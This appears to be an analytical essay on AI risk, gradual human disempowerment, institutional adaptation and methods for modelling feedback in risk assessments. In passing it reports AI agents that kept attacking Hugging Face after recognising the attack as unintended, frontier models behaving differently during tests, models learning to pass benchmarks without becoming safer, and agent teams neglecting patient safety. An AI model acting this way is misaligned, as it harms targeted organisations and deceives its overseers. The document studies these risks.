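An overloaded regulator can hire more evaluators if its government wants to keep AI under control and acts soon enough. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) doubt that governments will always want to keep AI under control on their citizens' behalf. They argue that people could gradually lose influence over the state, the economy and culture without any AI system seizing power.

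The argument applies even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) likewise expects that well-behaved systems can together cause serious harm through competition and the way institutions react to them.

### Why institutions listen to people

People influence institutions openly when they vote or choose what to buy, but also because institutions need them. A state relies on taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and if it treats them badly enough it faces strikes, unpaid taxes and officials who refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of rentier states, which are funded by income from oil or other resources. These states need little tax from their citizens, so they have less reason to give them a say.

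The law may stop protecting people if they are no longer needed. Courts do uphold the property of people who never work, and Norway has stayed democratic despite its oil wealth. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and its people still work and pay taxes. Its example shows that established institutions can survive a new source of income, not that they would survive if the state hardly needed anyone. Kulveit and colleagues respond to hopes of redistribution by arguing that a state will protect people who have lost economic power only if it still answers to them, and the same argument applies to legal protection.

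The people who enforce the law can also refuse to misuse it. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) models what could happen when AI takes over some of their work. A government introduces AI-assisted procedures with clear criteria and good records, so that reviewers can catch illegal decisions. A later government with worse intentions inherits these procedures. It no longer has to persuade many officials to bend the rules to turn an agency against its opponents, because it can revise each decision until it passes review. In the model, once obvious violations have become too risky, making procedures more standardised and easier to audit can increase the danger. The result is theoretical and doesn't show how often this happens.

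Kulveit and colleagues next argue that AI reduces the need for people. If AI does most paid work, wages provide less of the tax base, and automated offices and armies employ fewer people who could refuse an order. One objection is that votes don't depend on wages. Political parties compete hard for pensioners, whose votes count as much as anyone else's. This objection is good for the near future but less convincing for a world with very little human work, because today's pensioners live among workers whose taxes and cooperation the state still needs. Kulveit and colleagues also expect voting itself to matter less as AI takes over more of the thinking that politics and culture depend on.

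Competition leads institutions to replace people with AI faster. A company whose managers check every AI decision will be slower than a rival that lets the AI decide, and a country that keeps people in charge may fear falling behind. Kulveit and colleagues discuss ways societies could limit adoption, such as requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing income from AI. They regard these limits as stopgaps, since societies give up more by keeping them as AI improves, and one country's limits don't bind another.

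### When losses in one area spread to others

The last part of the argument is that changes in one area of life can reinforce changes in another. For example, companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence politics, and the resulting laws can make them richer.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that automation directly reduces people's economic influence by 10 units. Each unit of economic influence they lose reduces their political influence by 0.5 units, and each unit of political influence they lose reduces their economic influence by another 0.6 units. The feedback gain is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the total economic loss is 10 / (1 − 0.3) ≈ 14.3 units and the political loss is about 7.1. An analyst who held politics fixed would estimate an economic loss of 10 units and no political loss.

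Economic losses could instead make voters demand help. If their pressure on the government wins back 0.3 units for each unit lost, the gain is −0.3 and the economic loss shrinks to 7.7. Much of the disagreement over gradual disempowerment is about whether this gain is positive or negative. Industrial workers who lost out could strike and vote for labour laws. Kulveit and colleagues expect such checks to weaken as AI spreads, because a strike achieves little if employers don't need the strikers.

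AI could also help citizens defend their interests. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI delegates, which would represent people faithfully and keep pace with other AI systems. However, a government could still ignore what people want, even if their delegates explain it.

Their final conclusion, that people would lose influence permanently, also requires the losses to continue until nobody can reverse them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these accounts all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled, institutions would have more time to respond, although a stall alone wouldn't restore influence that people had already lost.

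### How governments hear the public

People can also lose influence while the state still needs them. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, describes government as a loop. Citizens submit votes, petitions, complaints and lawsuits, and institutions turn these into decisions. The institutions then explain their decisions so that people can challenge them and respond.

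Suppose a ministry asks for comments on a new rule and confirms that each one comes from a real person. Officials used to take a long, well-argued comment as a sign that its author cared and knew something about the subject. It is no longer good evidence of either when anyone can get one from a chatbot in a minute. The officials may misjudge what the public wants even though none of the comments is fake.

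The draft describes seven ways in which AI could damage this loop:

- People who consult similar AI models may start to express similar opinions.
- Chatbots that flatter their users may harden the opinions those users already hold.
- AI-written submissions can overwhelm government offices.
- Plausible falsehoods become much cheaper to produce than to check.
- Decisions made with AI may be too obscure or too numerous for courts and auditors to review.
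- A government that buys a leading AI model also takes on rules that its developer built in.
- People lose bargaining power in several areas at once as AI replaces their work and participation, much as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

Training models to behave better would help with some of these problems, such as flattery, but not others, because officials would still need time to read a million polite, accurate letters. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that all seven problems are already visible to some degree. The surges in court filings and benefit claims are good evidence that offices are overloaded, though they don't show that officials no longer know what the public wants. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also acknowledge that easier communication could make new forms of democracy possible.

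### Capable AI or weak rules

If better AI makes oversight harder, institutions should be under more strain where the systems are more capable. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) looked for this pattern in six arrangements for governing technology, ranging from American courts' use of software that predicts reoffending to the voluntary commitments of leading AI developers. He rated each on six standards from political theory, including whether the people affected can challenge decisions and whether anyone can correct or stop the system.

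Rost found that the reason AI systems are opaque changes as they become more capable. COMPAS, a sentencing tool that predicts about as well as untrained volunteers, is opaque because its developer treats the method as a trade secret. If a court ordered disclosure, a statistician could check it. Disclosure helps less with frontier models that behave differently during tests, because even full access to their parameters and training records may not reveal how they will behave in use.

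The ratings don't establish that the growing gap in ability causes the strain. Rost was the only rater and had also developed the framework. The most capable systems in the sample are also subject to some of the weakest rules, so either the ability gap or the weak rules could be responsible. Two cases suggest that rules matter a great deal. Rost rated accountability as "strained" for sentencing software but "strong" for the American regulator of medical devices, even though medical AI is harder to assess. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to study a strong, mandatory inspection system for frontier AI.

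### The case that institutions will adapt

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. Even if AI methods improve suddenly, companies still have to build products, and people have to change how they work. Electric power barely raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because the gains came only when owners redesigned their factories around it. Similarly, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

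Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute that AI will make people unnecessary. They expect a growing share of jobs to consist of telling AI systems what to do and supervising them. Supervisors can audit systems, monitor them for unusual behaviour, restrict what they can access and install automatic cut-offs, so they need not approve every action. Regulators introduced new curbs on trading after automated trading apparently contributed to the 2010 "Flash Crash" in American share prices.

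Competition doesn't always reward carelessness. The self-driving car company Cruise fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo, partly because it lost its licence. Steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies did compete by cutting corners on safety until regulation stopped them. Narayanan and Kapoor give social media as a counterexample. Investigators can usually find out why a car crashed, but people still disagree about what social media has done to society, and regulators have been slow to act.

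Narayanan and Kapoor's main policy is resilience, the capacity to deal with harm. It includes early warnings, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) develops a similar idea. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given set of AI abilities at a given level of spread. Fixed-world analysis instead assumes that society stays the same while AI's abilities and spread change.

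Bernardi and colleagues show where society can intervene using the example of phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails to steal passwords. A company can make its employees' contact details harder to find, so that criminals send fewer emails. It can train staff to recognise the emails, so that fewer succeed. It can plant false documents on its servers, so that the thieves gain less. For AI systems that make important decisions, society can likewise restrict their use, require human review, or remove a harmful system from its role.

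Adaptation can have side effects. Bernardi and colleagues write that better defences could let developers release models more openly, which they count as a benefit. If developers do, some of the risk that the defences removed will come back.

### How fast AI has spread since

Narayanan and Kapoor's economic forecast has held up better than their account of risk. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they report that the journalist Derek Thompson accepted in May 2026 that growth was still average and American unemployment was below 5%. But Thompson, who wrote *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, thought the risks justified extraordinary government action, such as restricting which models companies can sell.

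In their reply, Kapoor and Narayanan explain that slow adoption by companies gives little protection against misuse, since a criminal can use a new model without reorganising a business. They estimate that the gap between the best models and publicly available ones is a few months at most. People who write their own lawsuits with chatbots also don't have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI. Slow adoption by companies is therefore a poor guide to how soon AI will affect courts and cybersecurity teams.

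The short gap supports Bernardi and colleagues' view that restricting access to AI becomes harder over time, and it makes adaptation more urgent. They noted that society took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and warned that AI might create problems faster than institutions could solve them.

Kapoor and Narayanan still prefer resilience to tight restrictions, but they criticize governments for doing so little to build it. They blame decades of added veto points and procedures for weakening the American state. When they wrote in 2026, they had seen no concrete federal action even on measures both sides of the debate supported, such as transparency and auditing.

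The 2025 essay also attributed the risks mainly to using AI rather than developing it. Incidents with unreleased models in 2026 are evidence against this. A model can cause problems during research even if the product built on it spreads slowly.

### What a late response achieves

The value of a response depends on its direction, its strength and when it begins. The table compares hypothetical responses over five years, with one column for a repeated harm, such as fraud, that causes 10 units of damage a month and another for an irreversible catastrophe with a hazard rate of 2% a month.

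| Response | Total repeated harm | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 70% |
| Cuts the risk by 80% after 6 months | 168 | 29% |
| Cuts the risk by 80% after 24 months | 312 | 46% |
| Cuts the risk by 40% after 24 months | 456 | 60% |
| Raises the risk by 20% after 6 months | 708 | 76% |

The strong response still prevents almost half of the harm from fraud when it starts after two years. The same response reduces the chance of catastrophe from 70% to 46%. But there is a 38% chance that the catastrophe happens before the response begins, in which case even a correct response comes too late to help.

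Delay can weaken the response itself. By the time a government acts, companies and public offices may rely on AI so heavily that they can carry out only half of the planned restrictions, as in the fourth row. In an example from Bernardi and colleagues, helping workers early in a wave of automation may be much easier than restoring order after mass unemployment has destabilised society.

Acting quickly doesn't help if the response is the wrong one. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that restricting powerful AI would take tools away from people who defend computer systems, while determined attackers trained their own models. A government that waits for better evidence loses time but may avoid that mistake.

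A country that will act in the second year suffers as much harm in the first year as a country that never acts. To tell them apart, an assessor has to look for preparations, such as budgets, trained staff and legal powers.

### Reactions and new capacity in 2026

During 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computer systems. In one case, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Großmann cites an investigation by METR, which found that the agents recognised the attack as unintended but continued. One agent wrote that the task was impossible and that its "peers" were carrying out the attack.

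OpenAI's clearest response came after a separate incident in the autumn, when a research model gained limited internet access. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, it now trains frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These changes add oversight capacity and took weeks rather than years. They fit Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that developers will shut down and redesign systems that misbehave. But they cover only one company, which adopted them voluntarily and could reverse them.

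Congress also reacted, but without adding capacity. By mid-September its members had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Eleven had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter to the Senate from a coalition of organisations, citing the summer's incidents as grounds for binding safety standards and compulsory independent audits.

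AI then became an issue in the November midterm elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. In a poll cited in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. The newsletter Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that campaign groups funded by the industry did poorly and pro-safety groups did well, though AI seemed to decide few races. The result is weak evidence about the power of money, since many other issues affected the vote, but it suggests that voters could still get their views on AI heard despite well-funded opposition.

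By 4 December there were three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards.

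Even if a bill passed, the new regulator would still need money, offices, access to unreleased models and people who know how to test them, and AI companies compete for the same people. Bills that haven't passed lapse when the new Congress convenes in January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

The White House has moved faster. Its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. This could add real capacity within weeks if there are enough qualified auditors. Otherwise, developers may meet the deadline with superficial audits. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Such laws give officials more information, which helps only if someone reads the reports and acts on them.

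It isn't clear how much of this activity the incidents caused. OpenAI's pause followed directly from one of them, but Congress was also responding to an election, public worry about jobs and rapid progress in AI. California passed its law in 2025, before the incidents.

Federal law is likely to come late even if Congress now acts quickly. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after the bill became law. If that happened in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028, about two years after the incidents cited in the letter to the Senate. If the length of task that AI can complete doubled every six months, it would by then be 16 times what it was at the time of the incidents. Congress could pay for evaluators to start training during the wait.

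## How risk assessments can include the feedback

Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals try to break into a country's hospital computers 1,000 times a year and succeed in 2% of attempts, or 20 times. A developer is about to release an AI model that will raise the number of attempts to 1,300. A fixed-world analysis keeps the success rate at 2% and predicts 26 successful attacks a year.

Tests of the model can't rule out either of two very different results. Hospitals might use the same model to find and repair flaws in their own systems. If that cut the success rate to 1.2%, there would be 15.6 successful attacks a year, fewer than before the release. Alternatively, the extra attempts might set off more alerts than security staff can review. If the success rate then rose to 3%, and the easy targets attracted 1,600 attempts, there would be 48 a year.

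| | Fixed world | Hospitals use the model | Reviewers are overloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 1,300 | 1,300 | 1,600 |
| Success rate | 2% | 1.2% | 3% |
| Successful attacks a year | 26 | 15.6 | 48 |
| Time to repair a known flaw | Unchanged | Shorter | Unchanged or longer |
| Backlog of alerts | None | None | Growing |

Counting attempts would reveal the overload but couldn't distinguish the first two cases. Counting successful attacks could distinguish them, but only slowly. The expected numbers of successful attacks in the first three months are 6.5 and 3.9, and an assessor who used the count to choose between the two cases would be wrong more than a quarter of the time. After a full year, the assessor would still be wrong about one time in eight. The assessor could tell sooner from repair times and backlogs, because every flaw and every alert adds data.

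In the overloaded case, the direct effect of 6 extra attacks grows to 28, a feedback gain of about 0.79. In the case where hospitals end up safer than before, attacks fall below the original 20 because the release also gives hospitals a better tool. Negative feedback can't explain this drop, because under the formula for the final effect, hospitals that only reacted to the extra attacks would prevent some of the 6 but never all of them. An assessor therefore has to consider how a model directly helps defenders as well as how defenders respond to attackers.

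### Written assumptions with triggers for revision

The easiest method is to write down what an estimate assumes about the world and which findings would be reason to reconsider it. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose a similar rule for evaluations of AI models, under which developers would publish and justify their assumptions and outside experts would review them. The paper lists seven assumptions behind forecasts of future models and three behind tests of existing ones, such as the assumption that evaluators have drawn out everything a model can do. A developer that couldn't justify its assumptions would have to stop development.

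All ten assumptions are about AI models and how to test them, but the same format works for hospitals, criminals and reviewers.

| Assumption | Evidence | Trigger for revision |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals make about 1,300 attempts a year | Hospitals' incident reports | More than 360 attempts in a quarter |
| Hospitals repair flaws as fast as last year | Scans of hospital systems | Typical repair time rises or falls by a quarter |
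| Staff review alerts within a day | Time stamps on alerts | Backlog exceeds a week's work |

The first trigger is a compromise between false alarms and missed changes. An average of 1,300 attempts a year is 325 a quarter, and 1,600 a year is 400 a quarter. If attempts were independent, a trigger at 360 would raise a false alarm in about 2% of quarters and miss the overloaded case about 2% of the time. Real attacks come in campaigns, so both error rates would be higher.

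Jackson and colleagues suggest recording the evidence for each assumption and the analyst's confidence in it, then checking the assumptions against incident databases, intelligence about attackers and records of how people use AI models. The experts at their workshop didn't agree on how often to update a risk model, but they generally agreed that important news, such as a much more capable AI model or a new kind of attack, should prompt a revision without waiting for a scheduled date. Under the European code of practice, according to the law firm BCLP, companies reassess risk at least every 12 months, and sooner if they doubt that their framework is adequate. Another law firm, Gilbert + Tobin, describes lighter evaluations at "trigger points" early on, monitoring after release, and a new assessment before each update of the company's report on a model.

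Tracking shows which assumption has failed, but not how much the risk has changed. It also misses changes that nobody thought to list, such as the ransomware gangs' switch to data theft. Barnett and Thiergart propose that high-risk development continue only if the assumptions hold with very high probability. That rule is too strict for assumptions about the background, because nobody can be that sure what criminals will do next year. A more workable rule would restrict access to the model until the developer has revised its estimate.

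Developers could update safety cases in the same way, by stating in advance which findings after release would weaken the argument and what they would then do. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco, Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) describes a precedent. The US Food and Drug Administration asks for a plan that sets out how an AI medical device will change after approval and how the company will check each change. That plan covers changes to the device, but a safety case would also need to cover changes in the world around the AI system.

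### Scenarios that state who responds and how

An assessor can give a separate risk estimate for each possible response, much as a forecaster can give one probability if the government acts and another if it doesn't. Each response has to be specific enough to check. "Hospitals adapt" is too vague, but "two-thirds of hospitals use the model to scan their systems within four months" specifies an actor, an action and a deadline, so readers can find out whether hospitals have the staff and money to do it.

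The responses can also occur together. If hospitals use the model while their reviewers are overloaded, and the two effects multiply, the success rate is 1.8% (2% × 0.6 × 1.5). With 1,600 attempts, the expected number of successful attacks is 28.8. This is close to the fixed-world estimate of 26, even though almost all the inputs are different.

Averaging the scenarios can hide a serious risk. Suppose the assessor gives the fixed world a probability of 50%, the safer case 30% and the overloaded case 20%. The average is 27.3 attacks a year, so an insurer that cares only about the average could use the fixed-world estimate. That estimate would not be enough for an emergency team that can handle 40 attacks a year, because there is a 20% chance of 48.

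No set of scenarios covers everything. Participants in the workshop suggested that many current methods may therefore give only a lower bound on risk. That is true when the missing scenarios are ways to cause harm, but leaving out ways to prevent harm makes an estimate too high.

### Bayesian networks, which can't contain loops

Scenarios become hard to manage when many uncertain factors interact. A Bayesian network can combine these factors, as the scenario method of Murray and colleagues does for the steps of an attack. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) sketches a network for phishing that includes both attack and defense. The quality of AI-written emails and the strength of email filters both affect the chance that an employee opens a malicious message.

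A study they cite shows why the network should include both sides. Its automated phishing emails persuaded 54% of recipients to click, as many as human experts did, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. The study also found that an AI model used as a detector caught 97.25% of phishing emails with no false alarms. If every email had to pass that detector, and the ones it missed were as persuasive as the rest, about 1.5% of the automated emails would lead to a click, compared with the 54% that a test of the attacking model alone would give.

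A network can also combine expert opinion with new data, by treating an expert's confidence as a number of imaginary observations. Suppose an expert estimates the hospital success rate at 2%, and the network counts this estimate as 200 attempts with 4 successes. If 12 of the next 400 attempts succeed, the updated rate is 16 out of 600, or 2.7%. If the estimate had counted as 2,000 attempts, the updated rate would be only 2.2%, although criminals succeeded in 3% of the new attempts. Strong initial beliefs are useful in a stable world, but they make it slower to recognize a change. The analyst can avoid this by giving old evidence less weight or by letting the rate vary over time.

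The main difficulty is the ban on loops, because the overloaded case contains one. Successful attacks attract more attempts, which overload reviewers, so more attacks succeed. Jackson and colleagues mention that giving each quantity a date avoids this problem. Successful attacks in March then influence attempts in April, which influence the backlog in May, and no arrow leads back to where it started.

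Dated quantities require many more probabilities. Suppose every quantity can be low, medium or high. If the success rate depends on two other quantities, there are nine combinations, and each needs two probabilities (the third follows from them), or 18 in total. If the rate also depends on last month's attacks and last month's backlog, the total rises to 162. The same 162 can be used all year if people respond in the same way every month, but if people learn, each month may need its own set.

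Someone also has to maintain the network's structure, because new kinds of attack may need new arrows. When Jackson and colleagues built small trial networks, they found that enough published information existed but that extracting and combining it would take a lot of work.

### Simulating the loop

System dynamics is a method for simulating stocks, such as a backlog, and the flows that fill and drain them. A computer updates the stocks step by step, so loops cause no difficulty. A simple version of the hospital example has four invented rules:

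1. Criminals start with about 108 attempts a month, and each attempt sets off one alert.
2. Staff can review 100 alerts a month, and the rest wait.
3. The success rate is 2% with no backlog and rises by two percentage points for every 100 alerts waiting at the start of the month.
4. Each successful attack above the first month's level attracts ten extra attempts the next month.

In the first three months there are 7.1 successful attacks, compared with 6.5 in the fixed world. By the end of the year the total reaches 65, compared with 26. If staff could review 110 alerts a month, no backlog would form and the total would be 26.

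The simulation depends heavily on the fourth rule, which has not been measured. If each extra success attracted five attempts instead of ten, the yearly total would be 45. There would still be 7.1 attacks in the first three months, so assessors couldn't tell from early attack data which version was right.

An agent-based simulation gives each criminal, hospital and reviewer its own rule of behaviour. This is useful when averages mislead, for example because criminals concentrate on the few hospitals that are slowest to repair flaws. But the analyst needs a realistic rule for everyone involved, and standard rules may not fit AI agents.

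In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) ran a game in which 50 drivers repeatedly chose between two identical roads. They measured imbalance from 0, for an even split, to 0.5, for everyone on one road. Publishing the previous day's travel times reduced the imbalance among GPT agents from 0.48 to 0.23, but raised it from 0.06 to 0.44 among simulated drivers who followed a common formula for learning from experience. An analyst who used the formula to predict the AI agents' response would have got the direction of the change wrong.

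### Tests with groups of AI agents

Evaluators can avoid guessing such rules by testing real AI agents together. In the same traffic game, each road took 20 to 100 minutes, depending on the share of drivers who used it. When a daily message named the less crowded road, the GPT agents averaged 64 minutes. Ezaki and colleagues then added a sentence warning that many drivers would see the message and might switch. This forecast was self-defeating, because about 96% of the agents then took the other road, and the average rose to 95 minutes. An agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone, but few did, and the pattern lasted for 100 rounds.

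Groups of people who received the same warning stayed close to an even split between the roads. In mixed groups, people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' trips averaged 80 minutes and the people's averaged 44. Because the people adapted, total travel time was lower than in an all-agent group, but the agents still had most of the delay. Claude and Gemini models also shifted away from the recommended road after the warning, though they didn't settle on one road as the GPT agents did.

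Testing agents one at a time can completely miss such effects. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) compared groups of nine agents that had to divide their requests between two services. In some groups, all nine agents received the same number as an extra input, while in others each agent received a different number. In two of the models tested, agents in both kinds of group chose each service at nearly the same overall rate, but the groups' results were very different.

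Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied agents working together for one client. A single agent, or a team of one manager and eight programmers, had to write software that decides which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told that the software should catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

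With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 for the other models. So neither a model's general ability nor its result on one task reliably predicted how a team would behave on another.

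Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, notice that it would harm patients, and try to fix it when they did notice. Differences in these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The link was much weaker for the news task. Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with authority to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write a safety specification first.

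Agents may also work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) presents 77 scenarios in which several users share something scarce, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. It compares a single agent serving everyone with a team in which each user has a separate agent and the agents can send messages. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5 as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

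| Shared resource | One agent for everyone | One agent per user | Team after the best changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | Better than the single agent with 4 or 8 users, but not with 16 |
| Queue for software changes | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 95.3% |

In the computing task, many agents in large teams did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents acted at some point in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. The best remedy depended on the task. The computing teams needed a leader who ranked the jobs by value, while the clinic's agents needed stricter instructions about booking urgent patients. In a fourth setting, where agents arranged group meals and trips, putting one agent in charge of the final order made almost no difference. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages helped much more.

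Both studies found that teams usually did worse than a single agent, but better organisation closed much of the gap and sometimes reversed it. An assessor who tests only badly organised teams could therefore overestimate the risk. The tests also leave out most of the outside world. To apply them to the hospital example, evaluators would have to let agents review real alerts alongside staff while other agents attacked the system and adapted. That would be expensive. A single run of the 74 scenarios in the benchmark Paliskara and colleagues plan to publish uses about 3.4 billion tokens with teams of Opus 5 agents.

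Evaluators also need to vary the size of the change. In groups of 20 GPT agents, Ezaki and colleagues gave the warning to some agents and plain travel times to the rest. The average trip took 71 minutes with no agents warned, 65 with 5 warned, 80 with 15 and 95 with all 20. In effect, they measured part of the distribution map for this small game. A trial with only 5 warned agents would have suggested that the warning helped.

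### Staged release with a comparison group

Developers can release a model in stages to study how real institutions respond to it. BCLP lists staged access among the code's examples of safety measures. Staged access can also serve as an experiment if the developer randomly chooses who gets the model first. In the hospital example, half the hospitals could receive the model six months before the others.

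Successful attacks are too rare to be the main measure. The trial would need about 3,900 attempts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the success rate from 2% to 1.2% at the usual significance level. At 1,300 attempts a year in total, that would take six years. Repair time is a far more practical measure. If the model raises the share of flaws repaired within a week from 50% to 65%, about 170 flaws in each group would be enough to detect the change, or somewhat more if flaws in the same hospital tend to get similar treatment.

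Random assignment doesn't remove every problem:

- Criminals who fail at the better-protected hospitals may move to the others. The comparison would then exaggerate the benefit, because some of the difference would be displaced attacks.
- If criminals can already use the model, they can attack both groups with it. The trial measures what the model does for hospitals but not how much it helps criminals.
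- A new law or a shortage of security staff affects both groups, so the comparison misses it.
- The response to a small first stage may differ from the response to a full release, as in the traffic game.

A trial is still the best way to separate the model's effect on hospitals from improvements that would have happened anyway. Trials are much less useful for severe risks, because an attack that kills thousands may happen only once, and no developer could ethically expose one group to it for comparison.

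### Monitoring after deployment

Slower responses appear only after full release. Gasser and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which found that monitoring of deployed AI is still less developed than testing before release. NIST's six categories of monitoring cover how well the system functions, its day-to-day operation, its effects on users, security, compliance with rules, and large-scale impacts. An assessor studying feedback particularly needs data on large-scale impacts, along with records of staffing and backlogs.

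Gasser and colleagues warn that measurements also lose value over time. Developers train models to do well on public tests, and a model can learn to pass a test without becoming safer. Warning signs include a sudden run of near-perfect scores, shrinking differences between the best models, and scores that improve while real-world results don't. Gasser and colleagues recommend that every major evaluation framework expire unless someone shows that it still measures what it should.

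The claim that all measurements decay is strongest for public benchmarks. A developer can't train a model to reduce the true number of hospital break-ins the way it can train one to score well on a test. But the recorded number can still be wrong. Suppose there are 48 successful attacks and the overloaded reviewers notice only half of them. The hospitals record 24, slightly fewer than the fixed-world estimate of 26, and the assessor concludes that nothing is wrong. Security teams could detect the undercount by staging harmless attacks. If reviewers notice 50 out of 100 staged attacks, the 24 recorded attacks suggest a true total of about 48.

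### Objections, and a simpler alternative

Models that include feedback may need more numbers than anyone can supply, and Jackson and colleagues warn that fine detail can give a false sense of accuracy. For example, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define a gap between what AI can do and society's capacity to control it, both of which change over time, but concede that neither has an agreed scale. A graph of that gap would therefore look precise without measuring anything.

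The results may also reflect little more than the modeller's beliefs. The hospital simulation gave 65 attacks or 45, depending on a guess about criminals. However, the number falls to 26 in both versions if staff can review 110 alerts a month, so both lead to the same recommendation. Jackson and colleagues argue that such agreement can matter more for a decision than an accurate total. They also suggest averaging several models and giving more weight to those that have predicted better in the past, as weather forecasters do. That would work for common cyberattacks but not for catastrophes, which provide no past results to check predictions against.

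Building and checking a detailed model can also delay a decision. If an AI model is already in use, waiting doesn't stop the attacks.

A fixed-world estimate with a safety margin and an expiry date avoids much of this trouble. Doubling the 26 attacks gives 52, which covers the 48 in the overloaded case and any other case with a gain of up to 0.81. In the more pessimistic simulation, monthly attacks exceed twice the fixed-world level from the eighth month. A doubled estimate that expired after six months would therefore have been safe, but one that lasted the code's maximum of 12 months would not, unless a trigger had prompted an earlier review. The expiry date also needs a consequence, such as losing permission to offer the model, or people will keep using the old estimate.

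The margin is also a guess about feedback, and it only protects against underestimating the number of attacks. If hospitals would use the model to reduce attacks to 15.6, an assessor who plans for 52 may keep a useful tool from them. A margin is therefore better for deciding how many emergency staff to hire than whether to release the model. A regulator that has to decide quickly could start with the simple estimate and have a model that includes feedback ready before that estimate expires.

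### When feedback has to be in the model

Whether to model feedback depends on the likely gain, the length of the period and whether the decision can be reversed. An assessor can start by calculating how large the gain would have to be to change the decision. Suppose the hospitals can cope with 40 successful attacks a year, 20 would happen without the release, and the release directly adds 6. Feedback would have to multiply that direct effect by 3.33 to reach that limit.

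| Rounds of response within the period | Gain needed to reach 40 attacks a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 |
| 2 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 0.88 |
| No limit | 0.70 |

If the assessor is confident that the gain is no more than 0.5, the fixed-world estimate leads to the right decision over any period, since attacks would never exceed 32 a year. If the gain could be 0.8, attacks wouldn't reach 40 a year within three rounds of response, but they could with more rounds. The assessor then needs to know whether criminals and reviewers respond within weeks or within years, and should model the loop if the assessment period allows more than three rounds.

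The same check applies to feedback that lowers risk. If hospitals could cope with only 25 attacks, the fixed-world estimate of 26 would count against the release, but a gain of −0.5 would bring attacks down to 24. Leaving out the response would then lead to the wrong decision, even though the response changes the estimate by only two attacks.

When the developer runs the model on its own computers, it can restrict access if attacks rise. A simple estimate may then be enough, provided that monitoring detects the rise and the developer acts early in the feedback loop. If anyone can download the model, the developer can't recall the copies. The relevant period lasts as long as criminals find the copies useful, so the assessor should use the last row of the table and model any feedback whose gain could plausibly reach 0.70. Withholding the model is easier to reverse than releasing it, but hospitals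 would lose months in which they could have used it to repair flaws.
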